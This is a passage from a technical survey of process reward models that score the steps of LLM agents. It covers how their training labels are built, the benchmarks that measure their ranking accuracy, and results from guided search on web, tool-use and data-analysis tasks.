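### Step-level Q-value models for agents

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already used tree search to make preference pairs for agents. Their tasks were WebShop, a simulated online shop, and HotPotQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. At each new state, the search sampled five actions and ran the agent from each to the end of the task. The search stopped after 30 rounds, or as soon as one attempt earned the full reward.

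They then took the best attempt in the tree and paired each of its actions, as the chosen one, with the alternative at that point that had the lowest estimated value, as the rejected one. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on these pairs with a step-level DPO loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with DPO's log-ratio score in place of f. The agent proposes five actions at each step, and the trained model only scores them by their log-ratios.

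The table gives the average reward on 100 test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with step scores | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

All the training pairs came from Phi-3-mini, the weakest agent, yet the scores helped the other three as well. On WebShop, all four agents ended up between 0.60 and 0.64, although they started far apart. The quality of the scores may have limited further improvement.

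Phi-3-mini also scored higher on WebShop with step scores (0.61) than with the best of five complete attempts, as ranked by the environment's own reward (0.50). On HotPotQA the two methods were almost equal. When Zhai and colleagues trained the scorer on pairs of whole attempts instead of step-level pairs, the WebShop result with five candidates fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

On new pairs from the same agent, the scorer picked the labelled action 83 percent of the time for WebShop but only 67 percent for HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower HotPotQA result to its rewards, which are always 0 or 1, and to the rule that ends the search at the first success. Under this rule, some rejected actions may have had only one rollout, which an action with a 50 percent success rate would fail half the time. Actions can also be chosen by luck. If the hotel agent scrolls past the filter and happens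 to find a refundable room, scrolling becomes the chosen action.

### Learning from attempts that cannot be replayed

Monte Carlo estimation and tree search both rely on returning to an earlier state, which live websites rarely allow. Even if the agent buys nothing, a hotel room may sell out or change price between rollouts, so the rollouts no longer start from the same state. Labelling also takes many rollouts, 160 for a single 20-step attempt with eight rollouts per step. Zhai and colleagues present their method as an alternative to tree search because it doesn't need a reversible environment when the agent is running, but they still needed one to collect their training data.

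*Temporal-difference* learning needs only complete attempts, each run once from start to finish. It builds the label for a step from the PRM's own predictions for later steps and the final outcome. Xi and colleagues use it to train AgentPRM (Choudhury's method has the same name but is a different one). Write M_t for the PRM's current prediction at step t, T for the last step and r for the outcome. Without discounting of later rewards, the label for an earlier step is

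M_t + λ(M_{t+1} − M_t) + λ²(M_{t+2} − M_{t+1}) + … + λ^{T−t}(r − M_{T−1}).

Each term is a later change in the PRM's estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much distant changes count. The last step's label is the outcome.

For example, suppose an agent applies the filter (prediction 0.5), opens a room's page (0.6) and books the room successfully (outcome 1). With λ = 0.95, the value Xi and colleagues use, the label for the filter is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.9025 × 0.4 = 0.96. If the booking failed, the label would be 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the label would be 0.65 after a success and 0.40 after a failure. These labels are less noisy but depend more on predictions that may be wrong.

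In short tasks, these labels are close to the raw outcomes. WebShop attempts in this study last at most six turns, so the outcome has a weight of at least 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, in every label. The noise averages out mainly because the PRM is trained on 16 attempts at each task and has to give similar states similar scores.

AgentPRM's training objective has two terms. The term for what Xi and colleagues call promise is the squared error of the predicted action value, and the term for progress is the squared error of the predicted change in value from the previous step. If the PRM overestimates the values of two consecutive steps by 0.2 each, it gets the change right and the progress term is zero. If it overestimates the first by 0.2 and underestimates the second by 0.2, the progress term is 0.16. AgentPRM still outputs only an estimate of each action's value, whereas Setlur and colleagues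 add the advantage to the score itself.

Beam search with these scores gave large gains on two of three tasks. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent, with a search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. The first column is the fine-tuned agent without search. The value-only PRM was trained to predict, at every step, the final reward of the attempt. Figures are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI, a grid-world game, where they are average rewards on the same scale.

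| Task | No search | ORM | Value-only PRM | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a text game) | 29.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each task has only about 100 test cases, so the difference on BabyAI is not meaningful, but the lead on WebShop is too large to be due to chance. Removing the progress term made AgentPRM worse with every search method Xi and colleagues tried.

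They also trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels for comparison. These labels required 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times on BabyAI and 1.5 times in mathematics, and the resulting PRMs did worse in each case (70.5 percent instead of 76.0 in the WebShop search above). The paper's larger figure, an eightfold gain in efficiency, refers to computation when the agent is running, not to labelling.

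The comparison puts Monte Carlo estimation at an unnecessary disadvantage. Xi and colleagues ran 16 rollouts per step but used hard labels, which would give scrolling on the hotel page the same label as the filter more than 99 percent of the time. Soft labels might have done better. The researchers also started from a single attempt per task, so the Monte Carlo PRM was trained on fewer distinct states. Whatever the result, temporal-difference labels have the practical advantage of working in environments that can't be reset, though the attempts themselves still have real effects.

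### Step scores without step labels

ImplicitPRM, mentioned earlier, does without step labels altogether. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (2024), Yuan and colleagues explain why the log-ratios of single steps can serve as scores although training uses only labels for whole answers. The scores of the steps so far add up to a kind of average over everything that could follow:

β Σ log [π(a_i | s_i)/π_ref(a_i | s_i)] = β log E[exp(R/β)].

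The sum runs over the steps taken so far, R is the score the complete attempt will get, and E is the average over the ways the reference policy could continue.

In the earlier DPO example of booking a hotel, with β = 1, training raised the probability of the filter from 0.3 to 0.6, so the filter's score was log 2 = 0.69. Suppose that after the filter, the reference policy books a suitable room 80 percent of the time and the trained policy 95 percent. Training then makes the successful attempts 0.6 × 0.95/(0.3 × 0.8) = 2.375 times as probable and the failed ones 0.6 × 0.05/(0.3 × 0.2) = 0.5 times as probable. The average of these ratios over the reference policy's continuations is 0.8 × 2.375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2, and its logarithm is 0.69, the same as the filter's score.

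The equation holds for any two policies, so it doesn't make the step scores accurate. They are only as accurate as the model's scores for complete attempts, including attempts unlike those in its training data. iStar, a method for training agents, uses the same kind of log-ratio.

Oh and colleagues skip even the training on outcomes. Most language models have already gone through reinforcement learning, so they compare the finished model with an earlier version of itself and call the log-ratio the *progress advantage*. If reinforcement learning has found the best policy under a penalty of strength β, much the same algebra as for DPO gives

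Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log [π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)].

This holds even if the environment responds unpredictably. The reward itself can't be recovered in the same way, because it also depends on luck, such as whether a room sells out, and the agent's probabilities don't record that. Q and V here include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so this advantage averages slightly above zero under the trained policy.

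The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum, which Oh and colleagues admit outsiders can hardly check. It also gives the advantage only for whatever the developer rewarded in training. If that was mostly mathematics and polite answers, the proof doesn't show that the score is a good guide for an agent booking hotels.

The progress advantage worked fairly well for agents in the experiments. Oh and colleagues used it to choose the best of eight complete attempts on four benchmarks of tool use, shopping and customer service. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, the average success rate was 62.1 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for an average attempt and 54.9 percent when the best of three trained reward models made the choice. A single attempt that always used the most probable token reached 54.6 percent. The gain over that single attempt came entirely from two benchmarks, WebShop (42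 percent against 21) and airline customer service (72 against 60). On the other two, the progress advantage did the same or slightly worse.

The score can be combined across tokens and steps in many ways, such as taking the mean or the minimum. Oh and colleagues picked the best combination for each task, which inflates their results, although a fixed combination still beat the alternatives. None of these experiments used the score to choose an action before the agent took it, as a live website would require.

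The choice of reference model can matter a great deal. Companies rarely publish the exact model they started reinforcement learning from, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the base model. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained their own agent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With the true reference, choosing among 128 attempts by score yielded a successful one for every test puzzle. With the base model, choosing by score was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. In a second game, where moves go wrong at random, the two references helped about equally, and both did much worse than a perfect choice would.

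### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares the main sources of labels. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and two more on the public Math-Shepherd and PRM800K data.

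The PRMs were evaluated on two tests. The first, ProcessBench, measures whether a PRM can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one. In the second test, each PRM chose the best of eight complete solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of 8 (%) |
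|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though there were less than a third as many of them as in Qwen's rollout set. The best-of-8 test reversed the order, with Qwen's rollouts first, the judge second and the human labels last. This fits the earlier finding that Math-Shepherd's PRM beat one trained on PRM800K. But the differences in best-of-8 are about a point, and majority vote reached 66.2 percent, more than any of the PRMs. ProcessBench somewhat favours human labels, because people also made its reference answers, by a similar standard of correctness.

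Rollouts mislabel some correct steps as wrong and some wrong steps as correct. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 54 percent of the sound solutions, compared with 95 percent for the one trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because the completer often fails on hard problems even from a correct step, so the step gets a low label. A wrong step can get a high label when the completer repairs the error. If a solution states that 7 × 8 = 54 and a later step recalculates the product correctly, the rollout succeeds and the false step gets credit.

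Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. About 40 percent remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard labels were clearly better than soft ones once this filter had reduced the noise, but there was little difference without it. This makes sense when the aim is to predict correctness, because a step can be correct even if the completer usually fails from it.

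Zhang and colleagues object that rollouts estimate future success, whereas a PRM should evaluate whether the current step is correct. This objection is weaker for agents, because a high label is reasonable for a wrong click that the agent can easily undo.

Rollouts can overvalue a mistake that the agent later repairs if the final check doesn't count the harm it caused. Suppose the hotel agent books the non-refundable room, notices the terms, and then books a refundable one. A program that checks only for a suitable booking reports a success, so rollouts give "Book now" a high value even though the user has paid for two rooms. Keeping only the examples where a judge and the rollouts agree wouldn't fix this. The judge would rate the first booking as bad, so the filter would discard the example and the PRM would never learn that the click was bad.

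## Testing whether a process reward model ranks steps correctly

Researchers can test a PRM without running an agent. They give the PRM recorded states, each with a known good action and some known bad ones, and count how often it scores the good action higher. These tests take little compute and are repeatable, but the results depend heavily on which states and bad actions they include.

### The benchmarks

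| Benchmark | Material | What the model must do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | About 3,400 mathematical solutions | Find the first wrong step, if any | Varies with length |
| WebRewardBench | 776 states on websites | Rank the right action above four others | 20% |
| WebPRMBench | 1,150 states on websites | Rank the right action above four others | 20% |
| ToolPRMBench | 984 states in tool use | Pick the right one of two calls | 50% |

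ProcessBench offers no alternative steps to compare, and it counts a correct but useless step as right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that spotting wrong steps and judging final answers are different abilities, so a good score on one cannot replace a score on the other. Choosing an agent's next action is a third ability, because several candidates may be free of errors and only one may help.

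WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues built alongside Web-Shepherd, has 707 states from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on websites, and 69 from WebArena, a set of resettable copies of websites. WebPRMBench, from the WebArbiter team, also has 707 Mind2Web states, plus 201 from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena (office tasks in business software) and 30 from AssistantBench (open-ended research on live websites). ToolPRMBench consists of the tool-call pairs that Li and colleagues built.

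### Accuracy on pairs, states and tasks

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the right action above one rejected alternative. BoN accuracy is stricter, because the right action has to outscore every alternative in the state. Suppose a PRM scores the actions on two hotel pages, and each page has four rejected actions. On one page it ranks the filter above all four, and on the other it ranks the filter below "Book now" but above the other three. It gets seven of eight comparisons right, so its pairwise accuracy is 87.5 percent, but its BoN accuracy is only 50 percent.

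Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 has a pairwise accuracy of 82.1 percent on WebPRMBench. Its BoN accuracy is the share of states in which it gets all four comparisons right. If its mistakes were independent, this would be 0.821⁴, or about 45 percent. It is actually 65.5 percent, so the mistakes cluster in hard states. GPT-5 gets an average of 0.71 comparisons per state wrong, all of them in 34.5 percent of the states, so those states average about 2.1 mistakes, compared with 1.3 if mistakes were independent. One difficult website collection can't explain the clustering, because GPT-5's pairwise accuracy is between 80 and 85 percent on all four collections.

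Some clustering of errors is inevitable because the same right action is in all four comparisons. If the PRM has trouble recognizing that action as right, it can get several comparisons wrong at once. A PRM that scored every action at random would have a pairwise accuracy of 50 percent and a BoN accuracy of 20 percent. If the four comparisons were independent coin tosses, all four would be right only 6 percent of the time. On WorkArena, the smaller Web-Shepherd had a pairwise accuracy of 50.0 percent and a BoN accuracy of 21.2 percent, almost the same as random scoring.

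Two models can also rank in the opposite order on BoN accuracy and pairwise accuracy. GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-5 on pairwise accuracy, at 83.7 percent, but lower on BoN accuracy, at 60.3 percent. BoN accuracy measures the ability an agent needs to pick one of five candidates, but it is slightly too strict for a knockout contest, where the right action doesn't have to be compared with every other candidate.

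*Trajectory accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the model ranks the right action first at every step. If a model is right at 90 percent of steps and its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps of a task right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. On the WebArena part of WebRewardBench, the larger Web-Shepherd has a trajectory accuracy of 85 percent. The published percentages for that part are all multiples of five, which implies 20 tasks, 17 of which Web-Shepherd got right. These tasks are short, with about 3.5 states each, so 85 percent corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.4 percent per step, again assuming independent errors. That accuracy per step would give a trajectory accuracy of 39 percent over 20 steps, the median length of the hard tasks in Web-Shepherd's training data.

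Kim and colleagues also report the *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives partial credit when the right action is not ranked first. Each state scores 1 if the right action is ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, and the scores are averaged. GPT-4o with a reference checklist reaches a mean reciprocal rank of 69.7 percent on the WebArena states, but its trajectory accuracy is 15 percent.

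A PRM's trajectory accuracy can differ from the success rate of the agent it guides. The agent can recover from many wrong clicks, and it may never propose the bad action that would have fooled the PRM. It may also fail to propose the right action.

### Rankings on web tasks

On the full WebPRMBench, the 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter has an average BoN accuracy of 74.6 percent, 9.1 points above GPT-5. Most of the lead comes from Mind2Web, which resembles WebArbiter's training data. On Mind2Web, WebArbiter scores 89.5 percent and GPT-5 scores 62.4 percent. A version of WebArbiter built on a newer 8-billion-parameter model reaches an average of 76.7 percent on the full benchmark.

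SurfPRM's training data overlap with Mind2Web in the same way. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* therefore leaves out Mind2Web and tests only on the other three sets, to measure transfer to unfamiliar tasks. On those sets, WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 shrinks to 3.1 points. The table combines the September 2026 results for newer models with the earlier ones for WebArbiter. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives every state equal weight.

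| Model | Pairwise, average of three sets | BoN, average of three sets | BoN, all 443 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter, 8 billion parameters | 88.7 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 86.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 81.9 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| SurfPRM, 9 billion | 86.3 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 82.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.9 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
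| Qwen3.5-9B, SurfPRM's untrained base | 80.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 59.6 | 33.1 | 34.2 |

The order of the top models is not reliable. Getting one more of AssistantBench's 30 states right raises a model's average by more than a point, and Gemini-3.7-Flash is ahead of GPT-5 on that average because it got three more of them right. If every state is weighted equally, the top six models are within 3.4 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

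The firmer result is that trained PRMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters do about as well as much larger general models. Those general models include the cheaper "Flash" versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest models would do. The choice of base model also matters a lot. Before PRM training, Qwen2.5-7B averages 44.0 percent, while the newer, slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B averages 64.0 percent. Training on SurfPRM's pairs adds 12 points to the older model's average and only 4 to the newer one's.

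Web-Shepherd's position at the bottom is harder to reconcile with its results on WebRewardBench, where it ranked the right action first in roughly 95 percent of WebArena states. On WebPRMBench's larger WebArena set, it did so in 44 percent. The added states may be harder, and WebRewardBench also supplies a reference checklist for each task, which Web-Shepherd needs for its best results. A PRM's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another, even when both use the same websites. Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter and the best tool-use PRM each came first on a benchmark that its own developers built.

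### Transfer to tool use

Oh and colleagues observe that PRMs trained for one domain often fail in others. For example, Li and colleagues used ToolPRMBench to test three models built for mathematics and one PRM built for websites. All four averaged between 49.2 and 52.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The averages hide results on individual benchmarks that are far from random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose the right call in 69.4 percent of the pairs from ToolTalk but only 29.7 percent of those from GTA, while Math-Shepherd scored 33.6 percent on ToolTalk and 59.3 percent on GTA. With 86 and 118 test pairs, scores near 30 percent are too low to be explained by chance. These models evidently respond to some feature of the calls that correlates with the right answer in one benchmark and the wrong answer in the other.

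Near-chance scores are also normal for models of this size without the web training. Qwen3-8B, on which Kim and colleagues built the larger Web-Shepherd, scores 53.7 percent, while that Web-Shepherd scores 49.2 percent. So the web training didn't help with tools and may have done slight harm. Size helps more, with Qwen3 scores rising steadily from 43.9 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0 percent at 14 billion.

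ToolPRM-GRPO, the version that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, averages 78.6 percent across the four subsets. This is higher than Claude-4.5-haiku (75.1 percent), GPT-5 (74.4) and Gemini-2.5-flash (73.2), but only because of its large lead on BFCL, where the labels are in doubt. On the other three subsets it averages 76.0 percent, while each of the larger models averages about 84. Training on tool calls clearly helps a small model, but there is only weak evidence that it makes a small model better than a large general one.

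### Judging an agent that analyses data

Data-analysis agents write and run code to answer questions about files. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether six PRMs built for mathematics and general reasoning could judge such an agent. The agent made up to 16 complete attempts at each of 450 questions in the DABStep benchmark, and a PRM scored the steps and used those scores to choose one attempt. With 16 attempts, the PRMs chose a right answer for 23.6 to 34.2 percent of the questions. Choosing the most common answer, without a PRM, was right for 38.0 percent.

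Qiu and colleagues found two typical mistakes. The PRMs missed *silent errors*, in which the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone on a map. The program saved the picture, but the zone wasn't in it, and the PRM approved the step. The PRMs also penalised useful exploration. An agent that hasn't yet seen a file's layout may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right one. The PRMs often gave the failed guess a very low score, even when such attempts ended in a correct answer.

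Their own 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM, addresses both problems. It can run code to inspect the data before scoring a step, and call other models to read documents and images. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can correct and 0 to an irrecoverable mistake. A larger language model labelled more than 7,000 training examples, and its labels agreed with people's in 86 of 100 spot checks.

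With DataPRM choosing among 16 attempts, the agent answered 40.9 percent of the 450 questions correctly, 13 more questions than with majority voting. On 78 tasks from a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, the advantage was two tasks. Interaction with the environment played a modest role in Qiu and colleagues' comparison, although they call it critical. A version without code execution or the middle score reached 38.9 percent, so the two features together account for nine questions. They also increase computation. DataPRM uses about 21,500 tokens per check, three times as many as GenPRM, one of the general PRMs.

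DataPRM uses a step's result to score it, which suits work on files that the agent can reload. On the hotel page, a score given after the agent clicks "Book now" would come too late to prevent the charge.

### Whether better test scores mean better agents

A benchmark for PRMs is useful only if models that score higher on it also make better choices when an agent is running. Li and colleagues tested this for ToolPRMBench by having various models pick the best of eight candidates during search on GTA and BFCL. Their description doesn't specify whether the candidates were single calls or whole attempts. Models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench produced larger gains, and the correlation was strong on both GTA and BFCL. Models with less than 50 percent accuracy on ToolPRMBench often made the agent perform worse than it did without search.

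This result is also evidence about the puzzling BFCL labels, because the gains from search depend on whether the agent completes its task, not on an annotator's opinion of each call. If accuracy on the BFCL pairs correlates with success on BFCL tasks, the labels probably contain some real information about which calls are better. However, stronger models tend to be better at both judging pairs and guiding searches, so a correlation across models doesn't show that training a given PRM to a higher test score would make it more useful.

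On websites, the model that scores higher on a benchmark does not always guide an agent better. On WebPRMBench's WebArena states, GPT-4o-mini has a BoN accuracy of 56.7 percent and the larger Web-Shepherd model has 43.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite order when a PRM picks one of five candidate actions at each step of a live task. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Web-Shepherd raised the success rate on a WebArena subset from 23.5 to 34.3 percent, while GPT-4o-mini as its own judge raised it only to 24.5 percent. A model that judges its own proposals may repeat the misunderstanding that produced them. The benchmark can't measure this effect because its rejected actions come from many different models.

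### What the tests leave out

These agent benchmarks label exactly one action per state as correct, but a real page often has several valid actions. If a rejected action is valid, a good PRM loses credit for preferring it. If each of four rejected actions has a 3 percent chance of being valid, 11 percent of states contain at least one valid alternative, and even an ideal judge would score well below 100 percent. An audit of WebArbiter's training pairs found far more false negatives than this example assumes. For WebPRMBench, Zhang and colleagues filtered the alternatives more carefully and had people review them, but they don't report how many errors remained.

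To avoid false negatives, Zhang and colleagues kept only alternatives that were clearly invalid or made no progress. This filtering under-represents close decisions between two reasonable actions, where a PRM could help most. The type of action is also a clue to whether it is right. Typing into a field makes up 20 percent of the right actions but only 8 percent of the rejected ones, so a typing action is about twice as likely to be right as a click.

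The states also come from successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues chose the shortest one for each task, and annotators removed any remaining detours. The test therefore has few pages that an agent reaches only by mistake. It may also penalise caution. On the hotel site, opening the cancellation terms before booking isn't part of the shortest route, so the benchmark could count it as making no progress.

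*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with 1,000 complete attempts by tool-using agents, of which 528 failed. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The experts agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps. Both could consult labels from the same three language models, which may have raised their agreement, although those models matched the final labels only 67 to 72 percent of the time.

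The 20 language models that Fan and colleagues tested labeled too many steps as positive and had trouble telling neutral exploration from mistakes. Many steps in failed attempts were also good, including 64 percent of those on BFCL. An agent with a high share of good steps can still complete few tasks. The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of good steps, because it often gave up before it could make further mistakes.

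None of the accuracy measures weights mistakes by the harm they do. A PRM that ranks a useless scroll above the filter loses as much credit as one that ranks "Book now" above it, though only the second mistake costs the user money. Two PRMs with the same BoN accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to use on a live website.

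## Using step scores to choose actions and search ahead

A PRM that ranks recorded actions well may not help an agent finish its tasks. The simplest way to use one is to let it choose the agent's next action on each page. Other procedures follow several lines of action at once or return to earlier pages. They need more model calls, scores that are comparable between pages, and an environment where the agent can undo its actions.

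### Choosing one action at a time

Best-of-N over single steps only requires the PRM to rank the actions proposed at the same step. With N = 5, each step takes five calls to the policy to propose actions and five to the PRM to score them, instead of one call to the policy.

How much a PRM helps depends on which actions the policy proposes. The hasty hotel policy picks "Book now" with probability 0.5, the filter with 0.3 and scrolling with 0.2. Five independent proposals include the filter at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. With a PRM that ranks the three actions correctly, the agent applies the filter in 83 percent of cases, scrolls in 14 percent, and clicks "Book now" in the 3 percent where all five proposals are "Book now". If the policy then continues without guidance, its chance of success is 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.71, up from 0.3. But a PRM that wrongly ranked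 "Book now" first would raise the rate of unwanted bookings on this page from 50 to 97 percent, because 97 percent of sets of five proposals include that action.

A comparative PRM gives no scores, so it picks the action by knockout tournament. Suppose the five proposals are booking, filtering, scrolling, sorting by price and opening a hotel's page:

1. The filter beats "Book now".
2. Scrolling beats sorting by price.
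3. The filter beats scrolling.
4. The filter beats opening a hotel's page, and the agent applies it.

Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so choosing among five candidates takes four comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take ten. Running each of the four in both orders to cancel position bias raises the total to eight.

If "Book now" wrongly wins its first comparison, the agent won't necessarily click on it, because it still has to beat scrolling and the hotel's page. But the filter has to win three comparisons in a row to be chosen. If the PRM picks the filter in 90 percent of comparisons and its mistakes are independent, the agent chooses the filter 73 percent of the time.

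### Results on WebArena-Lite

The main test of this procedure on websites is WebArena-Lite, which *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes as a fixed set of 165 tasks. The tasks use copies of a shop, its administration pages, Reddit, GitLab and a map site. Three teams tested their PRMs on it with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini proposing five actions at each step. Web-Shepherd scored each action, while WebArbiter and SurfPRM used a knockout tournament between the actions. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the five sites.

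| Guidance | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the judge | 24.5 | 33.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on WebArbiter's supervised data | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| SurfPRM, 9 billion | 36.3 | 46.1 |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 40.5 | 47.0 |

These averages weight every site equally, although Reddit has only about 20 tasks and the shop about 45. In Kim and colleagues' own totals, Web-Shepherd raised the number of completed tasks from 52 to 65 with GPT-4o (31.5 to 39.4 percent) and from 39 to 57 with GPT-4o-mini.

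With 165 tasks and a success rate of 40 percent, the standard error is 3.8 points for one run and about 5.4 points for the difference between two such runs. By this rough measure, WebArbiter and SurfPRM did equally well with GPT-4o. WebArbiter's lead of about 6 points over Web-Shepherd could be chance, and so could Web-Shepherd's gain with GPT-4o. The gains of WebArbiter and SurfPRM over no guidance, 15 and 14 points with GPT-4o, are probably too large to be chance. Comparing results task by task would be more precise, since the runs share most of their tasks.

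Part of those gains may come from differences between experiments. Zhang and colleagues copied the results for unguided agents and for Web-Shepherd from Kim and colleagues, and the SurfPRM team then copied them from Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have used only about 155 tasks, judging by the percentages for individual sites. The software that shows pages to the agent and carries out its commands can also greatly affect success rates. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, GPT-4o without guidance completes 13.9 percent of WebArena-Lite, less than half of the 31.5 percent that Kim and colleagues found.

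The fairest comparison for WebArbiter is therefore with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, because Zhang and colleagues ran both themselves. WebArbiter led by 14 points when the agent was GPT-4o and by 16 when it was GPT-4o-mini. Both judges chose from five proposals by the same agent, so WebArbiter's lead came from choosing better among them.

A poor judge can make an agent less successful than it would be without guidance. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 23.6 to 15.8 percent when it judged its own proposals without a checklist. With a checklist, its success rate was 24.2 percent, about the same as without guidance, but the same judge reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 31.5 to 26.7 percent.

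*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* reports that SurfPRM beat WebArbiter by 8 points with GPT-4o. For this comparison, the SurfPRM team trained its own version of WebArbiter, using Qwen3.5-9B and about 10,000 of WebArbiter's supervised examples but no reinforcement learning. This makes the comparison a fair test of the two datasets, but 8 points is only about 14 tasks, or 1.5 standard errors. Despite its older and smaller base model, the full WebArbiter scored slightly higher than SurfPRM with GPT-4o and 4 points higher with GPT-4o-mini.

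SurfPRM's guidance appears to have hurt GPT-4o on GitLab, where the agent completed 56 percent of tasks without guidance and 41 percent with it. The SurfPRM paper suggests that code repositories look too different from the consumer websites in its training data. That is plausible, but the percentages imply 18 successes in 32 tasks without guidance and 14 in 34 with it, so the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points. The unguided run may also have been lucky, since Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the model trained on WebArbiter's supervised data all scored between 40 and 47 percent on GitLab, and only the full WebArbiter matched the unguided agent. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SurfPRM's guidance slightly improved GitLab results, from 34 to 38 percent.

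The agents in these experiments are old. Even the SurfPRM paper, from September 2026, used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* tests a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, but varies its memory rather than adding a PRM. It is unclear how much a PRM would help a strong agent from 2026. Such an agent's first proposed action is right more often, which leaves less room for improvement, and a PRM with 9 billion parameters may not recognise the mistakes the agent still makes. However, WebArbiter and SurfPRM helped GPT-4o about as much as they helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit may not shrink quickly as agents improve.

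### Single steps compared with whole attempts

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, used the same procedure in three simulated environments. These were the shop WebShop, the household chores of ALFWorld and the science experiments of SciWorld. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on demonstrations and then let it explore each training task in a tree of actions. Each action in the tree received the value

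Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ max Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),

where r_t is the immediate reward, which is usually zero until the end, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over the next actions that the tree contains. A second model learned to predict these values with a squared-error loss. At test time, the agent sampled several actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest predicted value.

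Because these labels take the maximum over continuations, they differ from the share of rollouts that succeed. Suppose the tree contains two continuations after scrolling on the hotel page, only one of which ends in a suitable booking. The average is 0.5, but the maximum is 1 if there is no discount. The average describes an agent that keeps choosing actions as before, while the maximum describes one that will choose the best available action later, which is closer to the truth when the PRM will guide the later steps too. However, a single lucky continuation can give a poor action a high value.

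The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column is for the best of six whole attempts, chosen using the environment's true reward, which isn't possible in practice.

| Test tasks | Fine-tuned agent | Best of six whole attempts | QLASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
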